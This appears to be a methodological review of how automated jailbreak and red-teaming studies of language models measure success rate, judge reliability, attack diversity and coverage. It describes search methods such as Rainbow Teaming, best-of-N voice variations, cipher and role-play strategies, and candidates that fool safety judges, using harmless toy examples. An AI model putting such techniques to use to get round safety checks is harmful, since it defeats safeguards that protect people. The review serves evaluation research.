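Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone. They sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), which supplied the requests, reports 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts, and 31% for a single plain attempt. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent gain from 31% to 88% could have come from the extra attempts. These models are obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that samples its answers.

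### Judge errors over many tries

Suppose that no attempt on a request really works, but the judge wrongly reports success in 1% of attempts. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − 0.99^N

If a judge is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly counts at least one failed attempt as a success is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. A paper could therefore report a 63% success rate within 100 tries against a target that was never jailbroken. In practice, a judge's errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the figure lower.

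False successes can outnumber real ones. If one attempt in 1,000 works and 1% of failed attempts are wrongly scored as successes, 10,000 attempts will contain about 10 real successes and 100 false ones.

Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer. They also programmed their search to ignore some kinds of answer that the judge often misclassified, such as very short answers and those that only restated the request.

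Reading the flagged answers removes false successes from the count, but it doesn't restore the tries that the program skipped by stopping at them. A request that might have succeeded on a later try therefore counts as unbroken. Hughes and colleagues say this is why some of their curves, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, seem to level off at high N. Reading only flagged answers also can't reveal successes that the judge missed. Both errors make the reported rate too low.

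Huang and colleagues rely less on human reviewers. Whisper transcribes each spoken answer, GPT-4o classifies it as a refusal, partial compliance or a violation, and people review only the partial cases. They therefore don't catch answers that GPT-4o wrongly classifies as refusals or violations. GPT-4o was also one of the six targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own output when they act as judges, though it isn't clear whether this would raise or lower a score for harmfulness.

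### Choosing the best round

Reporting the best of several rounds inflates a success rate even if the judge is perfect. In the earlier example, 15 rounds each had a true success rate of 0.70, and the best of them read about 0.85. With 25 runs per round, the standard deviation of one measurement is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 25) ≈ 0.09

A single round has a 9% chance of reaching 21 successes out of 25, a rate of 0.84. The chance that at least one of 15 rounds reaches that rate is 1 − 0.91¹⁵, or about 76%. With five rounds, the highest success rate would average about 0.80.

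If every round in Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o had a true success rate of 0.66, the highest measured rate among 15 rounds would average about 0.82, close to the 0.816 they report for the best rounds.

The real inflation is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and equally good, but a guided search builds each candidate on earlier results, and some candidates will be better than others. If one is much better than the rest, it will usually get the highest score, and luck will add less to that score. The calculation also assumes 15 rounds for every request, but the paper gives that number for only one of its tests. Retesting the winning candidates would remove the inflation.

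### How reliable the judges are

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Precision* is the share of reported successes that are real, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the judge reports. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on the same 596 answers, using the majority vote of three human annotators as the truth. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models with instructions to grade the answers. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate that each judge would report:

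| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The judges graded identical answers, so the range from 3% to 53% comes from the choice of judge. Gao did not test large commercial models or adjust the grading instructions, and better instructions might have raised the recall of the three general models. The results are a reason for caution about using cheap models as judges, but they don't show how well GPT-4o or its successors would judge.

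Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works only if the new answers contain about the same share of real successes as the set on which the tester measured precision. A more general method uses the relation that Chouldechova and colleagues give for single attempts:

reported rate = h·s + f·(1 − s)

Here s is the true success rate, h is the recall and f is the *false-positive rate*, the share of failures that the judge counts as successes. Solving for s gives

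s = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

For the HarmBench classifier, h is 0.974 and f works out at about 0.16. If the reported success rate is 20%, Gao's correction gives about 17%, but the formula gives about 5% because most of the reported successes are false. The formula relies on h and f staying the same from one set of answers to the next.

That assumption can fail when testers compare two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. These rates correspond to h = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first system, and h = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to count its answers as successes.

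Other recent checks of judges vary widely in their results. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations from eight pairings of attacker model and target. The paper compared three judges by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%, and the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B for their results. In the audio study by Feng and colleagues, four graduate students checked 20 answers for each combination of attack and defence, 360 in all. Their agreement with the automated judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.858, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

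*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It examines how judges perform when the attack, the target model or the data changes. According to *The Great Pretender*, they did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. A good score in one study is therefore weak evidence that the same judge will work in another. So the checks by Feng and colleagues and those for *ATTCK-R* are useful mainly because they used answers from the experiments themselves.

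Older judges could overcount or undercount successful jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges with the majority vote of three experts. The phrase-matching rule used with GCG counted 23% of failures as successes, while a small trained classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Human labels aren't perfect either, since the experts agreed with one another 95% of the time.

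### Searches that exploit the judge

These tests measure judges on previously collected answers. A guided search instead looks for inputs that score well, and an input can score well because it works or because the judge scores the answer incorrectly.

Suppose the judge for the toy model checks only whether the answer names a colour. Among 1,000 candidates, 5 get the model to say that the sky is blue and 20 get it to say, falsely, that the sky is crimson. The judge counts all 25 as successes. If the search keeps and mutates all 25, about four-fifths of its effort will go to the crimson candidates. If their descendants also produce false answers, the pool will stay full of candidates that do so, and the reported success rate will rise as the search gets better at finding them.

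Running each candidate 25 times averages out much of the judge's random error, but it doesn't correct systematic errors. The judge will accept "crimson" all 25 times, so the false success will look perfectly reliable.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites 2025 research on models whose deceptive answers sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. A search guided by such a classifier could collect these answers without ever getting the content it was designed to find.

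*ATTCK-R* uses the same judge to guide the attacker during a conversation and to decide the final result, so a mistake that misleads the search also inflates the success rate. A second judge for the final count would help if it didn't make the same mistakes. A person should still read some of the successes, particularly the late ones, because the search has had the most time to adapt to the judge by then.

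### Successes with little harmful content

An answer can be useless without being deceptive. The toy model might reply, "Certainly! The colour of the sky has fascinated people for centuries," and continue for a page without naming the colour. A judge that checks for refusals would count this as a success.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly, Lu and colleagues, addressed this problem with an automated grader. As Gao summarises it, the benchmark showed that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", because they avoided a refusal but produced little real content. The problem has continued with later models. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports frequent cases in which a model did not explicitly refuse but gave no substantively harmful content. That study's judge, SORRY-Bench, correctly classed these cases as failures, so a judge that assesses the content can avoid counting them as successes.

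Some answers may be empty because the changes that suppress a refusal can also make the request harder to answer. The target model may misinterpret a heavily altered prompt, or it may continue the story in a long fictional frame instead of answering.

Researchers also disagree on how much content a success requires. Hughes and colleagues count any information relevant to the harmful request, even if it is incomplete, because small pieces can still be misused. Feng and colleagues use a judge that counts only specific, actionable or directly requested harmful content. An answer that names two steps of a ten-step process might count as a success under the first standard but not the second. Neither standard measures whether the information is correct or whether the user could have found it with a search engine.

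### When two rates are comparable

Before concluding that one attack is stronger or one model safer, a reader needs to check that five things match.

- The requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests mentioned above and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten in the category of political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model that answers such questions gets a high success rate without doing anything dangerous.
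- The number of attempts, and whether the rate counts attempts, requests or retests.
- The judge and its threshold. According to *TRAP* (2026), the original judges for PAIR and TAP count only the highest rating on their scales as a success, whereas a keyword judge was more permissive. A change of judge can even reverse a ranking. In a 2024 study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.
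- The version of the target, including its filters and standing instructions. Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter when they tested Gemini, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Their rates don't apply to a product that keeps the filter on.
- The sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.

Sampling settings can affect the success rate over many attempts without affecting the rate per attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied these settings on two Llama-2 models, the success rate per attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt. It also gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and 49 attempts were often enough for those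 to succeed at least once.

Feng and colleagues set all ten audio models to choose the most probable token every time, so a plain request would get nearly the same answer on every repeat. Repeating it 20 times should therefore have raised the success rate only slightly above the 7% they measured for one attempt. The 46% success rate with 20 voice variations must come almost entirely from changes in how the request was spoken, including translation into other languages.

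Even identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different errors on different systems or attacks. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes cause more of the confused answers that judges mistake for successes. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack where the errors might differ. Researchers should also keep the result of every attempt, because readers usually can't convert the final percentage alone into another kind of rate.

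### Cost, time and harmless requests

A success rate doesn't show what each success cost. Dividing the time per request by the success rate in Feng and colleagues' undefended test gives the average computing time per success:

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|
| One narrative rewrite | 38% | 32 |
| Plain spoken request | 7% | 47 |
| 20 voice variations | 46% | 163 |
| 20 waveform variations | 22% | 262 |

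The attack with the highest success rate takes five times as long per success as the narrative rewrite. The plain request looks efficient only because it works on the easiest requests and makes no further attempt at the rest. These times also depend on the hardware, and a Best-of-N program that stopped at its first success would take less time than one that always makes all 20 variations. A tester who pays for a hosted model would care more about the price and the number of queries than about time.

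A low success rate can also reflect a model that refuses too much. In Feng and colleagues' undefended test, MOSS-Audio-4B had one of the lowest average success rates, 5% over the plain requests and five attacks, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests. Voxtral-Small-24B refused only 1% of harmless requests and had an average success rate of 54%. A model can have a low success rate without refusing as many harmless requests as MOSS-Audio-4B did. DeSTA2.5-Audio had a success rate of 10% and refused 18% of harmless requests.

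The refusal rate is also an incomplete measure, because it counts any relevant answer as acceptable. A defence that makes a model's answers shorter or vaguer could leave both the success rate and the refusal rate low while making the model less useful.

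## Diversity: in what respect the attacks found differ

A search that scores candidates only by whether they work does not reward finding a second kind of attack. Suppose the toy model outputs "blue" whenever a character in a story names the colour. A hundred versions of that story then score as high as a hundred unrelated attacks, and they are easier to find because each is a small change to one that already worked. GPTFuzzer's selection formula can reduce diversity further by favouring close variants of an early success.

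Training an attacker model can narrow the results even further. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) give the usual training objective, which is to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(attacker model ‖ original model)

KL measures how far training has moved the attacker model's probabilities from their starting values, and λ sets how much that distance counts. At the maximum, each prompt's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/λ). Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a story, which gets an average reward of 0.9, or a crossword clue, which gets 0.8. With λ = 0.02, the trained model writes the story e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, times as often as the clue, so the clue almost disappears even though it works nearly as well. A larger λ preserves more variety but leaves more probability on prompts that fail.

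Diversity matters to a developer, though not to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. A hundred stories reveal only one gap in the toy model's safeguards. If the developer trains the model on them, it may learn to refuse stories but still solve crosswords.

### Rainbow Teaming: a grid of attacks

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) make the search spread out. Their program keeps an *archive*, a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015 that keeps the best solution, or "elite", in every cell of a grid. Each round has six steps:

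1. Draw a parent at random from the archive.
2. Choose a different cell as the destination, with a preference for cells whose prompts work badly.
3. Have an attacker model rewrite the parent twice, first for the new category of harm and then for the new style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send it to the target.
6. Have a judge compare the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that got the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

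The judge votes several times, with the two answers shown in both orders, because language models can favour an answer for its position. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one, and because a score has a maximum, beyond which the search can't measure improvement.

Here is a toy archive with two subjects and two styles:

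| | Story | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | "A painter in a story names the colour of the sky." Answer: "Blue." | "Wat culur is teh sky?" Answer: a refusal |
| Sapphire | "A jeweller in a story describes a sapphire." Answer: "A lovely stone." | "Wat culur is a saphire?" Answer: a refusal |

Suppose the program draws the top-left prompt as the parent and the bottom-right cell as the destination. The first rewrite changes the sky to a sapphire. The second adds misspellings, producing "A paynter in a story names the culur of a saphire." This shares few enough word sequences with the parent to pass the filter. The toy model replies, "The colour of deep water." The judge ranks this hint above the old refusal, so the new prompt takes the cell. GPTFuzzer would have discarded it as a failure because the model never said "blue".

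The update also shows a weakness of the grid. The cell for misspellings now holds a story, and the story may be why the prompt got further. The program assigns each prompt to a cell before the attacker model writes it and doesn't check afterwards whether it fits, so two cells with different labels can contain the same attack. Samvelyan and colleagues chose to assign cells in advance because a classifier could put prompts in the wrong cells, and an attacker model left to itself could miss whole categories.

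### What Rainbow Teaming found in 2024

The success rates are historical, since the targets were small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. Two simpler versions of the search did worse against Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other took the parent prompt from the same cell the new prompt was meant for. An attack that works in one cell is apparently a useful starting point for finding an attack in another.

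Removing the wording filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the prompts share, from 0.42 to 0.79. The program had started to reuse effective prompts across many cells. A grid alone therefore doesn't keep the prompts diverse, because one prompt can fit many categories.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 specific harmful requests, using the same attacker model for both. According to the classifier Llama Guard, 66 of Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts worked, covering 41 requests, while 14 of PAIR's 2,000 worked, covering 11. With a different judge, the counts were only 8 successes for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR, so the ranking holds under both judges but the size of the lead is uncertain.

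The researchers then tested the attacks as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, paired the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives with safe refusals, and trained the model on them. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than a percentage point. But those 300 prompts came from the same grid and the same attacker model as the training data. A new search against the trained model reached a success rate of 39%, which is still far below 92% but is a much better estimate of the training's effect than 0.3%. The main results don't include a model trained on 1,200 near-identical attacks, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from diversity.

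*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) later tested its own version of Rainbow Teaming on four models released in 2024, with less success than the original. Its success rate was 36% to 47% on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the starting prompts, and 3% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B. This version used a much smaller attacker model and half as many rounds, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the newer models were safer.

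### Four measures and two hard cases

Researchers measure the diversity of a set of attacks in at least three ways and would like to have a fourth.

- *Word overlap.* Self-BLEU compares each prompt with the others and counts shared words or word sequences. Less overlap means more diversity.
- *Distance between embeddings.* A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two prompts is often (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their lists. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions.
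- *Number of strategies.* A person or a model labels each prompt as role play, misspelling and so on, and the tester counts the labels.
- *Number of underlying weaknesses.* This is the number of separate faults in the target that the attacks exploit.

A developer needs the last of these, and the other three are substitutes for it. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, point out that prompts can do the same job in different words or ask for contradictory things in similar words. Two toy cases show how much trouble this causes.

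In the first case, a tester has a hundred prompts that share few words but all rely on fiction. Two of them, "Continue the tale: a painter looks up at noon and mixes her paint" and "Write dialogue where Grandfather describes cloudless heavens," have no words in common. In the second case, the tester has only two prompts, "What colour is a clear sky? Reply in rhyme" and "What colour is a clear sky? Reply in Welsh," which share eight of their nine words. Suppose the rhyme prompt works because the model prioritizes finishing a rhyme over refusing, and the Welsh prompt works because the model's refusal training was all in English. Fixing either fault would leave the other in place.

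| Measure | A hundred stories, one weakness | Rhyme and Welsh, two weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Very diverse | Almost identical |
| Embedding distance | Fairly similar, if the embedding captures the subject | Almost identical |
| Strategy labels | One strategy or several, depending on the list | Two strategies or one, depending on the list |
| Underlying weaknesses | One | Two |

Word overlap gives the wrong answer in both cases. Embeddings may do better on the first, but they fail on the second because they represent what a text is about, not why it works on the target. Labels can give the right answer in both cases if the categories happen to match the target's separate faults. Wang and colleagues' list has separate entries for role play, hypotheticals and historical scenarios. Even if the model's only fault is that it is less strict about requests framed as fiction, a labeller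 could spread the hundred stories over all three.

One way to approximate the fourth measure is to train a model against one attack and see which others stop working. If training the toy model against stories also stops the crossword clues from working, the two attacks probably had something in common. The test is imprecise, because safety training can also make a model more cautious about everything. After Llama 2 was trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero. PAIR may have exploited the same weaknesses, or the model may just have become more likely to refuse in general.

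### Keeping more prompts: RainbowPlus

Rainbow Teaming discards the prompt that loses each comparison, even if it works well and differs from the winner. RainbowPlus keeps a prompt whenever a judge's estimated probability that the answer is unsafe exceeds a fixed threshold, so a cell can hold hundreds of prompts. It scores each prompt separately, so it can also judge many at once.

After 1,000 rounds against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus's archive held 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. This difference is weak evidence of greater diversity, because Rainbow Teaming can store only one prompt in each of its 100 cells. Dang and colleagues also report a diversity score, 1 minus a version of self-BLEU that counts single words, which was 0.84 for both methods. But they computed it on a reduced version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing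 all 10,000 would have taken too long. The score therefore doesn't show whether the other 10,000 prompts are new attacks or rewordings of those 100. Scoring a few random samples of 100 from the full archive would have taken little computation and given a first answer.

The success rates are clearer. With one prompt per cell, RainbowPlus reached 96% against Ministral-8B on one of six test sets, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus did poorly against GPT-4.1 Nano, succeeding on 6% of 400 requests, compared with 20.5% for a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo.

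### Trading success for diversity: Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts with blind sampling, without any search. An attacker model receives a written safety policy, such as a definition of privacy violations, and writes thousands of prompts that might lead a target to break the policy. Each prompt goes to the target five times and counts as a success only if all five answers are unsafe. The variety among the prompts comes from the attacker model's randomness.

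They then train the attacker model on pairs of prompts, one that worked and one that didn't, so that prompts like the first become more probable. They measure diversity by grouping the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy into topics and counting the topics. A third measure, *fidelity*, compares the perplexity of real user prompts with that of the attacks, and a higher value means that the attacks look more like something a user would type. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

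| Attacker model | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid an earlier topic | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successes | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes without near-duplicates | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| The same, and trained for fidelity | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The third and fourth rows make an unusually clean comparison because both attacker models trained on 2,000 successes per policy. For the fourth, Hu and colleagues started with 5,000 and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar prompts. This nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. Much of the collapse caused by training seems to come from repetition in the training data, which a developer can easily remove.

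The measure has a serious gap, though, because it counts topics and not ways of attacking. An attacker model that wrapped 346 different subjects in the same story would score 346. The paper says its diversity objective also covers attack strategies, but the count can't show whether those became more varied. Removing near-duplicates by embedding also improves, almost by construction, a score that depends on embeddings.

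Hu and colleagues say that their method reaches *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other setting improves one measure without making another worse. In their table, the last row beats the first on all three measures, but testing a handful of settings can't show that nothing better exists.

They also trained the target on the latest attacks, then retrained the attacker model on the improved target. After two rounds of this, the success rate had fallen only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the attacks still covered 306 topics. Training on attacks about hundreds of topics evidently left the target vulnerable in many ways. The version of the paper that Hu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 also reports success on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5, both models from 2024, with 30 prompts allowed per request.

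### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searches over strategies rather than wordings, somewhat as Mastermind does. Each candidate combines a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical question, with a way of encoding the text, such as a simple cipher. A program turns the combination into a prompt. The archive is divided into cells by six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. A developer can therefore name how prompts in different cells differ, which is harder to do for clusters of embeddings.

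The search found more than ten combinations of strategy and encoding per model, but the models responded to them differently. Hypothetical questions in a cipher worked on GPT-4o-mini, while direct requests in the same cipher worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy led to the same ambiguous score of 0.4. The archive still filled up with prompts, because each cell keeps its best candidate even if that candidate never worked. These prompts were diverse, but they should not be counted as diverse attacks because they failed. Since their scores were identical, the scores also could not guide the search toward better prompts.

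The study is too small to support many conclusions about the models. Every prompt carried the same deliberately vague request, the judge looked for refusal phrases, and the population of 30 evolved for at most 30 generations. As is often the case with such labels, attacks labelled differently may also exploit the same weakness. For example, if a model's safeguards can't read ciphers, a hypothetical question and a role play may both work only because they are written in cipher.

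### Letting the groups form by themselves

*Speciation* avoids the need to choose a grid's rows and columns in advance. The program groups similar prompts into species as they appear and usually picks parents from the same species, so that a weaker species can keep developing instead of always losing to a stronger one.

Shelar and Desell tested two definitions of similarity and two ways of grouping prompts into species. Prompts counted as similar if their embeddings were close or, in the other version, if a language model judged that each implied the other. A prompt joined a species if it was close to the species' best member (the leader) or, in the density-based version, if a chain of neighbours connected it to the rest. Chains can put unrelated prompts in the same species. For example, a question about the colour of the sky may be close to one about a painting of the sky, which is close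 to one about the price of paintings.

In a collection of 3,139 prompts, combining chains with implication placed 81% of the grouped prompts in a species whose topic they didn't share. With chains and embeddings, the figure was 1.7%.

They then ran each version ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts per run. A moderation model scored the target's answers from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the median score of the 50 best prompts:

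| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Score of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The version with two species scored as well as any other, and using more species didn't reliably make the top prompts more varied. Scores varied widely between runs, so the differences in score between the two grouping methods could be chance. In every version, the best 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on, so dividing the population at most slowed the loss of variety.

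Two of the searches would rate as equal on scores alone, but they differed in where their strong prompts came from. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, the version with embeddings and chains had 21 species covering 20 topics. The version with implication and chains had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of the 70 descended from a single seed.

### Paying the attacker model for novelty

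A more direct remedy is to give the attacker model extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones, as in a 2024 method by Hong and colleagues that Wang and colleagues describe. The method measures novelty by word overlap and distance between embeddings.

Suppose the attacker model scores 1 for a success and another 0.5 for completely new wording. Repeating an old story that works scores 1, and a crossword clue that works scores 1.5. But if the program measures novelty by word overlap, the same old story in entirely new words also scores close to 1.5. The reward therefore discourages repetition but doesn't distinguish a new attack from a good paraphrase. According to Wang and colleagues, this method and a related one also traded some success for diversity.

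Their own system, QDRT, rewards the attacker model for hitting an assigned cell in a grid of 14 harms and 11 attack styles. The reward is

p(right harm) × p(right style) × p(unsafe answer)

where judge models supply all three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. An attack that works in the wrong style therefore earns little, which deals with the mislabelled cell in the toy grid, provided that the judge recognises styles correctly. Four attacker models share the styles between them, and the program regularly reassigns each style according to what each model tends to write.

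Wang and colleagues add up the harmfulness scores over all cells of the grid and report that QDRT's total is 26% higher than that of earlier methods. QDRT trains on the labels that define this grid and the earlier methods didn't, which gave it an advantage on this measure. A fairer test would count strategies using a list that none of the methods had trained on.

### What counts as a different attack in speech

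The gap between measured diversity and distinct weaknesses can be even wider with audio. If a hundred recordings of "What colour is a clear sky?" differ only in background noise, their diversity would be zero measured by word overlap but high measured by comparing waveforms. Neither measure would show whether all the recordings work for the same reason, such as unfamiliar sound making the model less likely to refuse.

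In a cascaded system, two recordings with the same transcript count as one attack, whatever the background noise. With an end-to-end model, a tester has to fix one attack and see which others still work. Feng and colleagues' guard model comes close to such a test. It stopped jailbreaks read aloud but few of the plain requests in varied voices. This suggests that wording and voice exploit different weaknesses, although the attacks using varied voices were allowed more tries. Their defensive instruction weakened both kinds of attack, so the number of weaknesses a tester finds depends on how narrow the fix is.

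Nobody has yet shown that different voices or noises exploit different weaknesses. The 70 speaking styles in StyleBreak and the 33 sounds in ERIS are labels, and may not correspond to distinct weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues found that recordings that had worked once seldom worked again, and that no single alteration worked on many requests. This suggests that the successful recordings exploited one general weakness by chance, rather than many separate ones. To test this, a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests with rain in the background, then try harmful requests with drums instead. If the model refused those too, but still answered harmless questions over the same sounds, rain and drums should count as one attack.

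## Coverage: what share of which space was tested

A count of distinct attacks shows how many weaknesses a search has found, but a tester also needs a total to compare against to know how many it has missed. *Coverage* is the share of a stated space that a test has reached. The figure means little unless the reader knows what the space is and what counts as reaching it.

### Why code has a denominator

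Software testers usually measure coverage as the share of a program's code that their tests have run. A program has a fixed number of lines and branches (the alternative routes at each decision), and a tool can record which ones the tests reach. Suppose a shop's program divides a discount by the number of items if the customer is a member, and does nothing otherwise. One test with a member who buys four items and another with a non-member reach both branches, so coverage is 100%. The program still crashes when a member's basket is empty, because it divides by zero. Full coverage therefore doesn't rule out bugs, but testers can use gaps in coverage to decide what to test next.

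Even for code, the denominator can be uncertain. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a researcher whose fuzzer has run 60% of a program's branches after a week. The other 40% may be hard to reach, or no input may be able to reach them, in which case the fuzzer has already covered every branch it can.

Prompts can also be counted, but there are too many for the count to be a useful measure of coverage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. One second of digital audio, with 16,000 samples that can each take 65,536 values, has about 10⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Any test covers almost 0% of either space. An ordinary program can have just as many possible inputs, but its branches divide them into a manageable number of groups. A language model does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so testers have to choose the groups themselves.

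They have used at least five kinds of group. Each can be complete for the toy model while a weakness remains:

| What the tester counts | Complete coverage | Weakness still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Questions about every blue thing on a list, in English | The same questions in Welsh |
| Attack strategies | Every strategy on a list of stories, quizzes and misspellings | Crossword clues |
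| Archive cells | A prompt for every combination of subject and style | A second story about the sky, which works where the stored one fails |
| Internal activations | Every neuron active in at least one test | An answer that appears only when two particular neurons are active together |
| Existing weaknesses | Every weakness that the search's own mutations can reach | A whispered question, if the search changes only text |

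A list can include only strategies that somebody has already thought of. Before people discovered the past-tense trick, a test could have used every known strategy and still missed it. The other four kinds of coverage have less obvious problems.

### Risk categories: Jailbreak-Zero's definition

Many papers use the word "coverage" without defining it. Hu and colleagues give a formula in *Jailbreak-Zero*. For P policies, each describing one category of harm, and L languages,

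coverage = (1/PL) × the number of policy–language pairs with x > N

where x is the number of unique successful prompts that the method finds for that pair within a fixed budget. With a budget of 10,000 prompts and N set to 1,000, a pair counts as covered if more than 10% of the prompts are unique successes. A prompt is unique if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third.

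Under this definition, failed attempts don't count toward coverage, so ten thousand varied prompts against a perfectly safe model would score 0%. When Hu and colleagues sent the same prompts to several models, coverage was 64% against Llama 3.1, 71% against Qwen 3, and 79% against Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Since the prompts were the same, the differences come from the models. The researchers acknowledge that a higher score can mean either a better method or a less safe model.

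A policy that counts as uncovered may still have weaknesses. On Llama 3.1 8B, an untrained attacker model covered 9 of the 14 policies and a trained one covered 13, so the untrained model missed weaknesses in at least four of the five policies it left uncovered. The score can also fall when a test becomes broader. Telling the untrained model to avoid an earlier topic made its successes more varied but reduced the number of covered policies from nine to eight.

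The formula allows for eight languages, which would make 112 policy-language pairs, but the experiments used only English. The best score, 93%, represents 13 of the 14 policies in English, or 12% of the 112 pairs. The measure also doesn't account for how serious the harmful answers are or how varied the successes are within a policy. For example, 1,001 differently worded prompts about a single kind of fraud would count as covering the whole policy on non-violent crime.

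### Archive cells: what a full grid can guarantee

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, August 2026) has the most careful analysis of archive coverage, though for a different kind of target. It uses MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming, to attack models that score each step of a piece of reasoning. An attack edits a correct solution to a maths problem so that its answer becomes wrong, and it succeeds if the model's score rises. The archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes.

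They separate three quantities that a report could call coverage:

- *Visited* cells are those in which the search tried at least one valid attack.
- *Exploited* cells are those in which an attack worked.
- *Repaired* cells are those for which, after retraining, someone has established an upper limit on the harm that remains.

The distinction between visited and exploited cells matters for jailbreaks as well, since Mitra's archive for Claude 3.5 Sonnet held only failed prompts.

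A model can also have more exploited cells and still be less vulnerable to these attacks. On a Qwen model, the archive search exploited 10 of the 25 cells, and the worst edit raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a model called RLHFlow, it exploited all 25, but the worst edit raised the score by only 0.005. With the same number of attempts on the Qwen model, random edits and a plain run through the whole grid each exploited 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for the archive search.

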